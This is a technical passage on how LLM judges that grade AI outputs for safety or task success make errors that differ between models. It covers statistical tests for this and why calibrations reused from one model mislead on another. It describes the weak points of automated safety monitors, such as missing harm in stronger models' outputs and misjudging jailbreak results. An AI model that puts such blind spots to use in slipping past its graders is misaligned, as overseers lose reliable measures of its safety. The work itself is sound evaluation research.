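Whether those extra flags are errors depends on the policy behind the gold labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit of safety judges, labellers counted an answer as harmful if it showed intent to comply, even if the instructions would fail. The judge is right to flag a useless recipe under that policy, but wrong to flag it under one that counts only usable help. Those errors are far more common for some models than for others.

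Panfilov and colleagues reliably detected these answers with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. An evaluator who can see only the model's text can't use a probe and needs gold labels from people who can tell whether an answer works.

### Mistakes the judge and the model share

A judge can also miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models give the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same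 wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that its mistakes are independent of those made by the model it grades.

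Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. If the judge and a graded model are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the wrong answers marked correct add 12 percentage points to the model's score. If they chose their wrong answers at random, the figure would be about 7 points. The judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones by marking correct answers wrong.

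None of this involved safety. A safety judge normally compares an output with a written policy and does not answer the prompt itself, so the result only partly applies. It seems most relevant where the verdict depends on technical knowledge. A judge that mistakes a dangerous chemical procedure for a harmless one will pass it, and a closely related model may be more likely to provide that procedure because it has the same gap in its knowledge.

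### Two safety judges on five million outputs

Beyer and colleagues ran the largest comparison of safety judges. They used ten types of attack, including plain requests, against 25 models on 300 harmful prompts, and graded all 5,269,564 outputs with two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT judge. StrongREJECT defines a successful attack more strictly and consistently gave lower success rates. The gap between the two judges' rates varied by up to 24% across models and up to 25% for specific attacks. It differed noticeably even among four models derived from the same base model, Mistral 7B.

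Nobody labelled these outputs by hand, so the comparison does not show which judge was wrong. A varying gap is also weaker evidence of differential error than it may appear. When both judges have fixed error rates, subtracting one flagged-rate formula from the other gives

gap = difference in false-positive rates + difference in J × true unsafe rate.

Suppose one judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, and another has 0.70 and 0.02. Their scores differ by 8 percentage points for a model that is never unsafe and by 25 for one that always is. Some of the variation that Beyer and colleagues found may therefore come from differences in the models' true unsafe rates.

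An evaluator can check whether judges' errors vary by model without gold labels by plotting one judge's flagged rate against another's, with one point per model. If both judges have fixed error rates, the points fall on a straight line, apart from sampling noise. Points well off the line suggest that at least one judge's errors depend on the model. The check works for scores that count single outputs, but it is only approximate for the scores in this comparison, which counted an attack as successful if the judge flagged any of its many attempts.

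A smaller case in the same paper does include human labels. OpenAI researchers compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. Beyer and colleagues estimated from the published chart that the automatic judge marked 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers put the rates at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.38).

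Error rates that are the same for every model can't explain how a difference of two points became 8.6, because they shrink true differences between models. Assuming that people and the judge read the same outputs, and that the judge caught every unsafe one, its false-positive rate was about 5% for o1 and 12% for Claude.

Defences can also change a judge's errors. Beyer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a judge raised more false alarms on models trained with circuit breakers, a defence that garbles a model's output when it starts to become harmful. A judge trained on ordinary answers and refusals has had little training on garbled text.

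### An audit of outputs that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares verdicts from four safety judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) with 6,642 human labels. The labelled outputs came from five types of attack on four open-weight models, using 100 prompts from HarmBench. The paper measures accuracy on a subset of 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack.

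On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. When half the outputs are harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1, or −0.10 for the Llama model and 0.16 for the Gemma model. Each combination has about 137 outputs on average, so each accuracy has a standard error of around 4 points. The 13-point gap is therefore only modest evidence that the classifier's accuracy differs between the two models, particularly since this example was picked from many in the paper.

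Changing the judges' thresholds did not help much. For Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge scored a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%. On several kinds of request, the judges nearly always agreed with each other and were still wrong.

These figures understate how well the judges would perform on a whole run. People labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which removed the plain refusals that are easy to grade. An exact copy of Model A's judge, which has a J of 0.80, would flag every output that the original had flagged. On those outputs, its sensitivity would be 1, its specificity 0 and its accuracy on a balanced set 50%. The four judges probably share some of StrongREJECT's mistakes, although they were not copies of it.

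The paper's percentages also don't match its counts. It reports 1,437 harmful labels as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless labels as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports fewer outputs at higher harm ratings. In that case, only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags were correct. If the percentages are right, 78% were correct, and an attack success rate corrected for precision would be 3.6 times as high.

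Gao found much better results for a dedicated safety classifier, which had a precision of 0.835 and a sensitivity of 0.974 on 596 human-labelled outputs from HarmBench's own validation set. Three general-purpose models used as judges had sensitivities between 0.06 and 0.65 on the same outputs, so each missed at least a third of the harmful ones. A trained classifier can therefore do well on material like its validation set and much worse on borderline outputs that another judge has already selected. The four judges in the audit are also older than those AI companies now use, so the audit's accuracy figures may not apply to current judges.

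### Stronger coding agents and more convincing failures

The best evidence on recent judges comes from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), which studies coding agents, language models that carry out programming tasks with tools. In the main experiment, 35 agents tried to fix the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. All of them used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model work from a command line, but they differed in model, settings or program version. A proposed fix, or patch, counted as working if it passed the project's own software tests.

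Three judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, read each issue and patch and predicted whether the patch resolved the issue. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts partway through because of an outage, so Li left it out of the main analysis. The other three all returned verdicts on 8,743 patches.

These verdicts concern task success, not safety. If we treat a failed patch as an unsafe output, then accepting a failed patch corresponds to missing an unsafe output, and rejecting a working patch corresponds to a false alarm.

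| Judge | Failed patches accepted, median agent | Range across agents | Working patches rejected, median agent | Rank correlation with agent success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% | 0.87 |

The ranges are wide partly because agents failed on different issues, and some issues are harder to judge than others. To remove that effect, Li compared the judge's verdict on each agent's failed patch with its verdicts on other agents' failed patches for the same issue, then averaged the differences over issues. The last column gives the correlation between this adjusted rate and the agents' success rates, which averages 0.82. The adjusted rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half.

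The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' working patches, but false acceptance rose faster. J therefore fell as agents improved, with a mean rank correlation of −0.75. A judge chosen because it worked well on last year's agents could be much worse at telling this year's successes from failures.

Li repeated the test with eight configurations of OpenHands, another coding agent, and found a mean correlation of 0.94. The follow-up used the same issues and judges, so it shows that the pattern extends beyond mini-SWE-agent but doesn't show whether it holds for new tasks. In a separate set of 1,106 attempts at web tasks, all 15 evaluators accepted failed attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of four agents, more often than other agents' failed attempts at the same tasks. All 15 accepted failed attempts by Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, less often. Experts had labelled these attempts,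 so the pattern also occurs with labels that don't come from software tests.

Differential error, a change in the judge's errors from one version of a system to the next, could be large enough to make a system appear to improve when it had not. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a higher effort setting and a newer version of mini-SWE-agent, the share of issues it solved fell by 0.4 percentage points according to the software tests. GPT-5 mini's verdicts implied a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6, both with 95% intervals above zero. Li compared 20 such pairs of successive versions using three judges and detected differential error in 32 of the 60 comparisons.

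This evidence is observational. More capable agents may write patches that look more professional, or their mistakes may be subtler, and Li's data do not distinguish between these explanations. Li checked whether faulty software tests could explain the pattern and found no sign of this. If the same relationship holds for safety, judges will miss more of the harm in outputs from more capable models, but no study described here has tested this with safety labels.

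### A rule that the reference ignored

Li also found a case in which a judge confidently preferred the worse of two agents. The agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handled simulated customer-service requests from the τ-bench benchmark. The sample had 108 shopping tasks and 47 airline tasks, and each agent attempted every task four times. An attempt succeeds if the customer database ends up in the correct state.

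On the shopping tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 62.0% of the time and Claude 71.1%, a nine-point difference. But when GPT-6 Sol was the judge, GPT-4o scored 17.8 points higher than Claude, with a 95% interval from 11.8 to 24.1. The other three judges ranked Claude higher but overestimated its lead, at between 11.3 and 21.1 points.

The agents' written policy forbids using a tool and messaging the customer in the same turn. Claude did this about 7.4 times per successful shopping conversation, and GPT-4o about 0.5 times. The benchmark's reward doesn't depend on this rule, but Li asked the judges whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in 31.7% of those rejections. It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's and never cited the rule.

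The published success rates imply about 391 successful conversations for Claude and 348 for GPT-4o across both kinds of task, so GPT-6 Sol rejected about 90% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. Without the roughly 111 rejections that cited the rule, Claude's figure would be about 61%, slightly below GPT-4o's. The rule could therefore account for the whole difference if the judge would otherwise have accepted those conversations.

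GPT-6 Sol was arguably applying the instructions correctly, and its verdicts were errors only because the benchmark defined success differently. A safety evaluation could have the same problem if the judge's prompt prohibits any procedural detail while the labellers' policy allows it in a refusal. A model that often adds such detail to its refusals would look less safe than it is, while models that rarely do would be unaffected. Comparing the judge's prompt with the labelling policy before the run takes very little effort and could prevent this kind of differential error.

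### Explanations that the data do not support

Judges may favour models from their own family, but Li's evidence for this is mixed. On the web tasks, a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and a Qwen judge accepted Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often. A Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Only these three of Li's 14 same-family comparisons had intervals that excluded zero. In customer service, GPT-6 Sol's errors favoured GPT-4o, but GPT-5 mini, also an OpenAI model, made errors that favoured Claude.

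Kim and colleagues found inflated scores for models from the judge's own company, but in their study each judge graded answers by comparing them with its own. Li's judges examined another model's work, where a shared wrong answer matters less directly. Using a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution, but it would not have prevented the errors in Li's data, because judges from different companies all accepted more failures from stronger coding agents.

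Li used 21 agents and 100 issues to test another plausible explanation, that an agent's confident summary of its work persuades the judge. Each judge saw every patch in three versions, in random order: alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. Adding the agent's own message changed the acceptance of failed patches by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None was distinguishable from zero, and the 95% intervals exclude average increases larger than about 1.0, 1.7 and 3.5 points, respectively.

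The test covered only short messages added to a code patch, so a judge might still be persuaded when it reads a whole conversation. The result doesn't contradict the effect of apologies, because the apologies were part of the answer being graded.

Li had also expected judges to accept more failures on tasks that other agents could solve, perhaps because those failures were near misses. The judges did so on the web tasks but did the opposite on the coding tasks, where they accepted failed patches 38 to 48 points less often on issues that every other agent had solved than on issues that none of them had. An evaluator therefore can't use prompt difficulty to predict how a judge's errors will vary, and has to test for differential error with gold labels.

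### Shuffling the model names

A fair test has to compare outputs that share a prompt as well as a gold label, because one model may fail on prompts that are harder to judge. Li's main test is a permutation test:

1. Have people label outputs from all the models on the same prompts.
2. Group the outputs by prompt and gold label, so that one group might contain every safe output to prompt 17.
3. For each output, take the share of its group that the judge flagged as the expected verdict.
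4. For each combination of model and gold label, add up the actual flags and the expected flags, and calculate the statistic below.
5. Shuffle the model names within each group and recalculate the statistic, several thousand times.

The statistic is

T = sum of (actual flags − expected flags)² / number of outputs,

where the sum runs over all combinations of model and gold label. If the judge's errors don't depend on the model, the real arrangement should look like one of the shuffles. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, with a T at least as large as the real T. Li used 9,999 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.0001, and all three coding judges reached it. On the web tasks, only 5 of 14 language-model judges showed significant differences after Li adjusted for the number of tests.

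Calculating T separately for each gold label lets the test detect false acceptance that falls with ability as well as false acceptance that rises with it. Li originally planned a simpler statistic that compared the agents' overall acceptance rates. In simulations with six agents, that statistic detected the rising pattern 82% of the time but never detected the falling one. The per-label version detected each pattern about 60% of the time. When the judge had no agent-specific error, the per-label version gave a false alarm in 5% to 7.5% of simulations, close to the intended 5%.

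If a model has several outputs for each prompt, the evaluator should move them together when shuffling. Groups add no information if they contain only one output or if the judge gave every output the same verdict. When the models are safe, few prompts will have unsafe outputs from more than one of them, so the test will be much better at finding differences in specificity than in sensitivity.

### McNemar tests for two models

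With only two models, McNemar's test is simpler. To compare specificity, the evaluator takes the prompts on which both models gave safe outputs and counts those where the judge flagged only one output. If the judge treats the models alike, each of these flags is equally likely to fall on either model.

Suppose people label responses to the same 300 prompts from Model A and from a second model that refuses at length, and both models' responses are safe on 250 of the prompts. The judge flags 25 of Model A's safe responses and 50 of the second model's, including 12 prompts where it flags both. That leaves 13 prompts where it flags only Model A's response and 38 where it flags only the second model's. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6 times in 10,000, so the judge's specificity almost certainly differs between the two models.

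The same test on unsafe outputs would have little power to detect a difference. With a true unsafe rate of 10%, perhaps ten of the 300 prompts would have unsafe outputs from both models. Even if the judge missed five of Model A's outputs on those prompts and none of the other model's, the p-value would be 0.06. To test sensitivity, the evaluator needs to find more unsafe outputs, for example by labelling a larger share of the flagged ones and reweighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

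### An interval for the difference in J

A p-value doesn't say how large a difference is. For that, the evaluator can estimate J for each model and calculate an interval for the difference. With random labels, the variance of each estimate is

variance of J = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/(unsafe labels) + specificity × (1 − specificity)/(safe labels).

If the two models' labels come from separate sets of prompts, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. If both models answered the same prompts, bootstrapping whole prompts accounts for any similarity between their outputs.

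Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both models, but a specificity of 0.90 for Model A and 0.80 for the other. The true difference in J is then 0.10. With 270 safe and 30 unsafe labels for each model, the standard error is 0.083, so the 95% interval would typically run from about −0.06 to 0.26. The interval includes zero, even though the McNemar test easily detected the difference in specificity, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 30 unsafe labels.

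Since very different error rates can give the same J, evaluators should also report intervals for the differences in sensitivity and specificity.

A judge may err differently on two models even when the interval for the difference includes zero. Li's 250 issues were enough to reliably detect differential error of about 8.4 points or more for a typical pair of versions, but half of the true differences between versions were under five points. Safety scores can be even closer, as with the 1.67-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. To rule out a difference in specificity that large, an evaluator would need about 800 labelled safe outputs from each model, assuming a specificity near 0.97 and separate samples.

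A judge can pass the permutation test and still have different overall error rates on different models. Suppose its specificity is 0.98 on prompts about weapons and 0.80 on prompts about drugs, whichever model it grades. If half of one model's safe outputs concern weapons, the judge's overall specificity on that model is 0.89. If another model is often unsafe on weapons and only a fifth of its safe outputs concern them, the overall specificity is 0.84. The permutation test would correctly show no dependence on the model, but using the first model's specificity to correct the second model's score would introduce an error. In Li's comparisons of successive versions, differences of this kind contributed 3.5 points of error on average, and the judge's different treatment of the agents contributed 6.4. Correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates usually made the comparison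 worse.

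## Why a calibration made on one model fails on another

Human labels are the expensive part of a corrected score, so evaluators would like to label one model's outputs and reuse the calibration for later models. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, a trusted label cost about 16 times as much as a judge score, and with a shared calibration each extra system added only the cost of its judge scores. This practice, called transported calibration, can fail because the new model may have a different true unsafe rate or the judge may make errors on it at different rates. The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle a different unsafe rate, but no method can handle different error rates without labels from the new model.

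### What each method reuses

Each method takes a different quantity from Model A's labels and assumes that it is the same for the new model:

| Method | Quantity reused | Value for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Regression calibration | Chance that an output is unsafe, given the verdict | 50% if flagged, 1.2% if passed |
| PPI | Average of gold label minus verdict | −8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.90 and 0.90 |

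Lee and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that these assumptions conflict. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of unsafe after a flag = odds of unsafe before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

A flag from Model A's judge multiplies the odds that a response is unsafe by 0.90/0.10, or 9. Model A's odds are 1 to 9 before the verdict, so a flag makes them even, which is the 50% in the table. A model with a true unsafe rate of 30% starts at 3 to 7, and a flag raises its odds to 27 to 7, a probability of 79%. A pass divides the odds by 9, which leaves a 1.2% chance that the response is unsafe for Model A and 4.5% for the other model.

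If a judge has the same error rates on two models whose true rates differ, the chance of harm given a verdict must therefore differ too, unless the judge is perfect. For an imperfect judge, the assumptions behind regression calibration and Rogan–Gladen can't both hold when the true rates differ. PPI's assumption conflicts with Rogan–Gladen's in the same way, because the judge's average error is (1 − J) × θ − (1 − specificity), which changes with θ unless J is 1.

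Regression calibration assumes that Model A's chances, 50% for flagged outputs and 1.2% for unflagged ones, also hold for other models. For this to be true of a model with a true rate of 30%, the judge would have to flag 59% of its outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.58. This is possible in principle, but there is no obvious reason why the judge's error rates would shift by exactly that much.

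Epidemiologists reached a similar view about questionnaires. Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish single transportability, in which the way people misreport carries over to another study, from double transportability, in which the distribution of true exposures carries over as well. Regression calibration needs double transportability. They quote the textbook by Carroll and colleagues, which says a calibration model holds across studies "much, much more rarely". A calibration model is more likely to hold across studies when everyone in a group receives the same measurement, such as one pollution reading for a whole town. An LLM judge grades each output separately, so its errors look more like those of a questionnaire.

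### Two new models, one old calibration

Suppose the evaluator knows the judge's error rates on Model A exactly and applies them to two new models. The judge has the same error rates on Model B, but Model B is unsafe 30% of the time. Model C, the model that refuses at length and describes the danger, is as safe as Model A, but the judge's specificity on it is only 0.80.

| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
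| True unsafe rate | 30% | 10% |
| Raw flagged rate | 34% | 27% |
| Regression calibration | 17.8% | 14.4% |
| PPI | 26% | 19% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30% | 21.3% |

For Model B, regression calibration gives 0.34 × 0.50 + 0.66 × 0.0122 = 17.8%. PPI subtracts 8 points from 34% to give 26%, and Rogan–Gladen gives (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 30%, which is correct. For Model C, all three methods start from 27% and give estimates that are too high.

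As before, the methods differ only in one weight:

estimate = Model A's true rate + weight × (new flagged rate − Model A's flagged rate).

The weight is 0.49 for regression calibration, 1 for PPI and 1.25 for Rogan–Gladen. For Model A's own score, the difference in brackets was only sampling noise, so a poor weight reduced precision but added no bias. The difference is 16 points for Model B and 9 for Model C, and labeling more of Model A's outputs does not reduce it. The correct weight is 1.25 for Model B and zero for Model C.

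The evaluator can't tell from their data which weight to use. A model with Model A's error rates and a true unsafe rate of 21.3% would have a flagged rate of 27%, the same as Model C's, so the evaluator can only distinguish the two with gold labels on the new model's outputs.

The confidence interval does not account for the error from applying Model A's calibration to Model C. With 300 random labels from Model A, the large-sample Rogan–Gladen interval for Model C would typically run from about 17% to 26%, well above the true rate of 10%. More labels from Model A would only narrow the interval around 21.3%.

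Regression calibration is the most accurate method for Model C because it removes about half of any difference in flagged rates between models. This improves the estimate when the difference comes from the judge's errors, but not when the new model really is more dangerous. Model B's calibrated score is 12 points too low, while its raw score is only 4 points too high.

### Regression calibration shrinks real differences

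With a yes-or-no verdict, regression calibration multiplies any difference in flagged rates by its slope b, which is the chance of harm for flagged outputs minus the chance for passed ones. If the judge's error rates are the same for two models, their flagged rates differ by J times the true gap, so

calibrated gap = b × J × true gap.

The calibration slope b is J × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)], where J is the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, and θ and p are the true unsafe rate and the flagged rate in the labelled sample. It follows that b × J equals ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdict and the gold label. Calibration therefore multiplies the true gap between two models by ρ², even when the judge has the same error rates on both. In Model A's labelled sample ρ² is 0.39, so the 20-point gap between Models A and B becomes 7.8 points.

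Pooling labelled outputs from both models only partly solves the problem. If half of the labels come from each model, 20% of the labelled outputs are unsafe and the judge flags 26%. A flagged output then has a 69% chance of being unsafe, and a passed one has a 2.7% chance. Applying these chances to each model's outputs gives estimated unsafe rates of 14.7% for Model A and 25.3% for Model B. The average of the two estimates is right, but the gap between them is 10.6 points, compared with a true gap of 20 and a raw gap of 16. Since b is the difference between the two chances, it can't exceed 1, so this calibration never widens a raw gap. When the judge has the same error rates on both models, evaluators who only want to compare them would do better with the raw scores.

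Shrinkage is worst when harm is rare. Suppose the evaluator calibrates the same judge on a model with a true unsafe rate of 1%, where ρ² is 0.066, and then tests a model with a true rate of 3%. The second model's calibrated score would be only 1.1%. A calibration fitted to Model A's labels can never produce a score above 50%, and it would give a model whose every output was unsafe a score of 45%.

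Correction methods can disagree widely on real data. In Said and Sani's study, the judge flagged 23.3% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses to future-tense prompts in Hausa. Regression calibration with the study's pooled labels, which cover three models and two languages, would raise this to about 44%, while Rogan–Gladen with the pooled error rates would lower it to about 14%. Determining which figure is closer to the truth would require enough labels on those particular responses.

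In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the judge's error rates fixed and the test set's true accuracy at 50%, and varied the calibration set's accuracy from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout. If they used the same judge as in their other simulations, calibrating at 25% would give an estimate of about 32% with regression calibration and 40% with PPI, instead of the true 50%.

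*Causal Judge Evaluation* confirms this result in a test of its own method, which calibrates a continuous judge score. The method's estimate was 14 percentage points too low when 30% of the calibration answers were positive, and 14 points too high when 70% were. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. The paper calls this "a genuine advantage" of methods based on error rates, but its own method was much more precise when the calibration set matched the test set.

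### Rogan–Gladen enlarges differential error

Rogan–Gladen avoids the shrinkage because it divides by J. The same division makes differential error larger. Write the new model's flagged rate as the rate that Model A's error rates would predict plus an extra part, d:

flagged rate = (1 − Model A's specificity) + J × θ + d,

where θ is now the new model's true unsafe rate, J is Model A's and

d = θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity.

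Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by J gives

corrected rate = θ + d / J.

For Model C, specificity falls by 0.10 and sensitivity doesn't change, so d is 0.90 × 0.10, or 9 points. Dividing by the J of 0.80 gives 11.3 points, which brings the estimate to 21.3%. If J were 0.3, the same 9 points would add 30 points to the estimate. Both Li and Fiedler derive this result.

This error can occur even when J is the same for both models. If the judge has a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.80 on the second model, J is still 0.80, but correcting with Model A's error rates would turn a true unsafe rate of 10% into a corrected score of 22.5%.

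The raw gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by J, plus the differential error d. Rogan–Gladen correction removes the shrinkage caused by J but enlarges the differential error, so whether it helps depends on the size and direction of d. With a true gap of 20 points and a J of 0.80, if the judge's extra errors narrow the apparent gap, the correction improves the comparison as long as d is below 16 points. If they widen it, they offset some of the shrinkage in the raw scores, and the correction makes the comparison worse once d exceeds about 1.8 points. When two models are equally safe, any differential error makes the corrected comparison worse than the raw one.

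Changing the weight in PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ reuses another model's labels and the judge has the same error rates on both models, the estimate is unbiased only if the weight is 1/J. With that weight, PPI++ is the Rogan–Gladen correction. The smaller weight that made PPI++ precise for Model A works only with labels from the model under test.

### A shared correction keeps the wrong order

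When the evaluator corrects two models' scores with the same error rates, the specificity terms cancel in the comparison:

corrected gap = raw gap / J.

As long as J is positive, this correction can't change which model looks safer. If the raw scores rank two models wrongly, the corrected scores also rank them wrongly, with a larger gap. When the judge gives only verdicts, regression calibration and PPI can't change the order either, because regression calibration multiplies the raw gap by b and PPI leaves it unchanged.

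Fiedler found this failure on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct one. The answer key supplied the gold labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing, and estimated the shared error rates from Qwen's answers alone, as if Qwen were an older model that people had already labelled. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, given as Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points:

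| Subject | True gap | Raw gap | Shared Rogan–Gladen (95% interval) | PPI++ with each model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 |
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | +4.4 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | +1.1 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge had rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers and 1% of Qwen's. If a correct answer stands for a safe output, these rejections are false alarms. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 points by the judge's J on Qwen, 0.38, gives about −33. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the ranking, and the correction widened its gap from −11.5 to −21.8.

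In biology, the labels were enough to detect the problem, because the 95% intervals for the difference in J excluded zero for both judges. In maths, the interval included zero (−0.25 to 0.02), so an evaluator might have used the same calibration for both models, yet the corrected scores showed a significant gap between two models that were practically tied. In law, the judge overrated both models by similar amounts, so the raw gap was almost exactly right, but the correction multiplied it by five.

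The PPI++ estimates used the same total number of labels, split evenly between the two models, and were closer to the truth than the shared correction in every subject. The biology estimate still overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, excluded the true lead of 4.8. Fiedler attributes this to the judge's very low J. An unlucky split probably contributed, since PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled answers when J is near zero, and both judges used the same calibration questions.

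Fiedler's simulations show that a shared calibration can fail even when sensitivity and specificity are equal and every other assumption holds. The true gap between the models was 5 points. When their J values differed by only 0.05, the shared correction's intervals contained the true gap too rarely, even at moderate values of J. Fiedler then fixed one model's J at 0.3 and raised the other's. Once the second model's J reached 0.6, the shared correction was more biased than the raw comparison, and its interval was less likely to contain the true gap.

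### Old error rates on new coding agents

Li tested transported calibration where developers would be most tempted to use it, on successive versions of the coding agents described earlier. For each of the 20 pairs of versions, Li estimated a judge's error rates on the old version's patches, used them to correct the new version's score, and compared the corrected improvement with the one measured by the software tests.

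The correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The average error in the estimated improvement rose from 3.8 percentage points to 19.5:

| Judge | Average error, raw | Average error, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 | 16.5 |

The raw comparisons were fairly accurate partly because two errors offset each other. The judges tended to favour the newer version, which added 6.8 points to its apparent improvement on average. Their low J also made the true improvements look about 4 points smaller. Rogan–Gladen corrected this shrinkage but also divided the 6.8-point bias by J. The judges' median J on these pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, and dividing 6.8 points by 0.3 gives about 23 points, close to the errors Li observed.

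Noise could also have caused some of the damage, because dividing by a small J enlarges sampling error. To measure this, Li simulated judges without differential error in two ways. The first simulation shuffled the verdicts as in Li's permutation test, which preserved how hard each issue was to judge. Correction still multiplied the average error by a mean factor of 1.71. The second drew each verdict at random using the judge's overall error rates, and the mean factor was 1.47. The observed factor was 5.20, higher than in any of the 200 runs of either simulation. Noise alone would therefore have made correction harmful for versions this close, but differential error made the harm much greater.

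The bootstrap interval for that factor is less useful. In 491 of 2,000 draws (24.6%), at least one old version's estimated J was zero or negative, so the correction made no sense and Li discarded the draw. The remaining draws gave a 95% interval from 3.46 to 5.19, which doesn't include the estimate of 5.20. Li also clipped corrected rates to between 0 and 100% in 35% of the comparisons, but the factor was still 4.98 in the rest.

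The correction did less harm when Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge, but it still raised the average error from 3.5 points to 5.2 on the part of the sample that this judge graded. How much the correction increases the error therefore depends heavily on the judge.

Li calibrated each of 15 evaluators on one web agent and applied the correction to another, which gave 180 comparisons. The correction raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points and increased the error in 58% of the comparisons. In a simulation that shuffled verdicts within tasks, it reduced the average error by 15%. The correction would probably have helped if the evaluators had treated the agents alike, so noise can't explain the failure.

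When J is close to zero, the correction can give impossible results, as it did for the customer-service agents. Applying one agent's error rates to the other was worse than the raw comparison in all 16 cases, with average errors of 28 points on airline tasks and 46 on shopping tasks. On the shopping tasks, GPT-6 Sol had wrongly put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead of Claude, and its J was about 0.11. Dividing that lead by J gives an impossible lead of about 160 points. Three quarters of the corrected rates for shopping tasks fell below 0 or above 100%.

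All of these experiments measured task success instead of safety. The algebra is the same for both, but safety judges may have a higher J than judges that must decide whether a patch works without running it. Dividing by J would then amplify the same differential error less.

### The case for reusing error rates

Lee and colleagues argue that reusing a calibration is sound when the judge's verdict depends only on the true label. They expect evaluators to collect human labels once, in advance, often in a set designed to reveal the judge's mistakes, and then to test later batches of data with different true rates. They think it reasonable to assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same if the judge model and its prompt do.

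Keeping the judge and prompt fixed guarantees only that the judge treats identical outputs the same way, and a different model produces different outputs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that length, style or prompt type could break the assumption that the judge's error rates stay the same. Their argument is strongest for a single model. For example, an evaluator might label equal numbers of Model A's safe and unsafe outputs, then use the judge's error rates on them to correct Model A's score on a new batch of similar prompts.

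Before reusing error rates on another model, the evaluator has to check that they hold there, which requires labels from that model. Fiedler points out that this cancels part of the expected saving, but suggests that evaluators can reuse a calibration in later evaluations once they have shown that it is stable for a particular judge and set of models. That could work for repeated tests of the same models, but it gives little assurance about a new version, since Li found that judges' errors often changed from one version to the next.

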